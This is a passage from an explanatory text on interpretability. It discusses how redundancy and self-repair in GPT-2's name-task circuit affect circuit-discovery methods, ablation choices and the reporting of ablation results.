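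With the numbers used earlier, removing either of two edges alone lowers performance by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. If the threshold is 0.2, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because performance falls by only 0.1. It keeps the other, because removing that one too would lower performance by a further 0.9. The finished circuit works but contains only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. A method that scores each edge separately in the intact model gives both a score of 0.1. If that is below its cut-off, it removes both, and performance falls by 1.0. Wang and colleagues found the backups in GPT-2 small only because they removed a whole group of heads by hand and then examined the model again, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues say is no longer standard practice.

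Interactions also affect the usual test of a finished circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much performance falls. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside the published circuit lowered the gap between the names by 1.44, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already ablated the circuit. Whether the outside heads increase or decrease the gap depends on whether the circuit is present, so the 1.44 is not a fixed measure of what the circuit leaves out.

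Artificial benchmarks can hide this problem. Some researchers test discovery methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the correct circuit is then known. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in any component they tested. A discovery method could do well on these 99 even if it can't handle redundancy.

The choice of replacement value also matters. On the name task, Li and Janson found circuits of 1,000 edges whose loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than the best they found with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The hand-made circuit also compared much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than it did. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had about 85% less loss than the hand-made one. Their search algorithm partly removes many edges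 at once and adjusts each edge while the others are partly removed, so it might detect some redundancy that scoring edges one at a time would miss. But they compared circuits by size and loss, which doesn't show whether the circuits include backups.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head has an effect of 2 logits and most others about 0.02. If self-repair masks 70% of the large effect, the remaining 0.6 logits is still 30 times the effect of a typical head. Rushing and Nanda concede that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow tasks, and that components near the cut-off may be misclassified if repair differs between them.

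The evidence from GPT-2 small supports both the reply and its exceptions. L9H9's apparent effect is almost nine tenths smaller when researchers remove the head than when they restore it, but it still ranks twelfth, well within a circuit of 26 heads. Some of the backups that resemble name movers fall far outside the top 26. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between removal and restoration effects on the name task is only 0.15. That figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because the order of the many unimportant heads counts as much as the order of the few important ones.

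The reply is therefore reasonable when the goal is to find the main components of an intact model. It is weaker when the goal is to find redundant components, and weaker still on the narrow tasks that researchers usually choose for circuit discovery. A list of the most important heads may be accurate despite self-repair, even if the circuit can't predict what happens when one of those heads fails.

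### Reporting a result

The statement "removing the name movers lowers the gap between the names by 0.28" is correct, but readers could take it to mean that the name movers hardly matter. A report should also say what the researchers held fixed and what could respond. The freezing experiment by Gong and colleagues could be reported like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When GPT-2 small loses its three name movers, the response of the eight documented backup heads preserves about 0.57 logits of the gap between the names. |
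| Prompts | Sentences from the name task, in four samples of 96 |
| Intervention | Set the outputs of the three name movers to zero. Then repeat the run with the eight backups frozen. |
| Held fixed | In the second run, the backups' outputs at the final token, at their values from the intact run |
| Free to respond | All other later heads, the MLPs and the normalisation, in both runs |
| Result | The gap is 2.57 in the intact model, 2.29 without the name movers, and about 1.72 with the backups also frozen. |

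Because other components remain free to change, the 0.57 is what the backups' response adds after the rest of the network has adjusted to the absence of that response. Freezing the normalisation or the MLPs as well could give a different number. The 0.57 also excludes what the backups contribute in the intact model, which happens to be 0.57 too.
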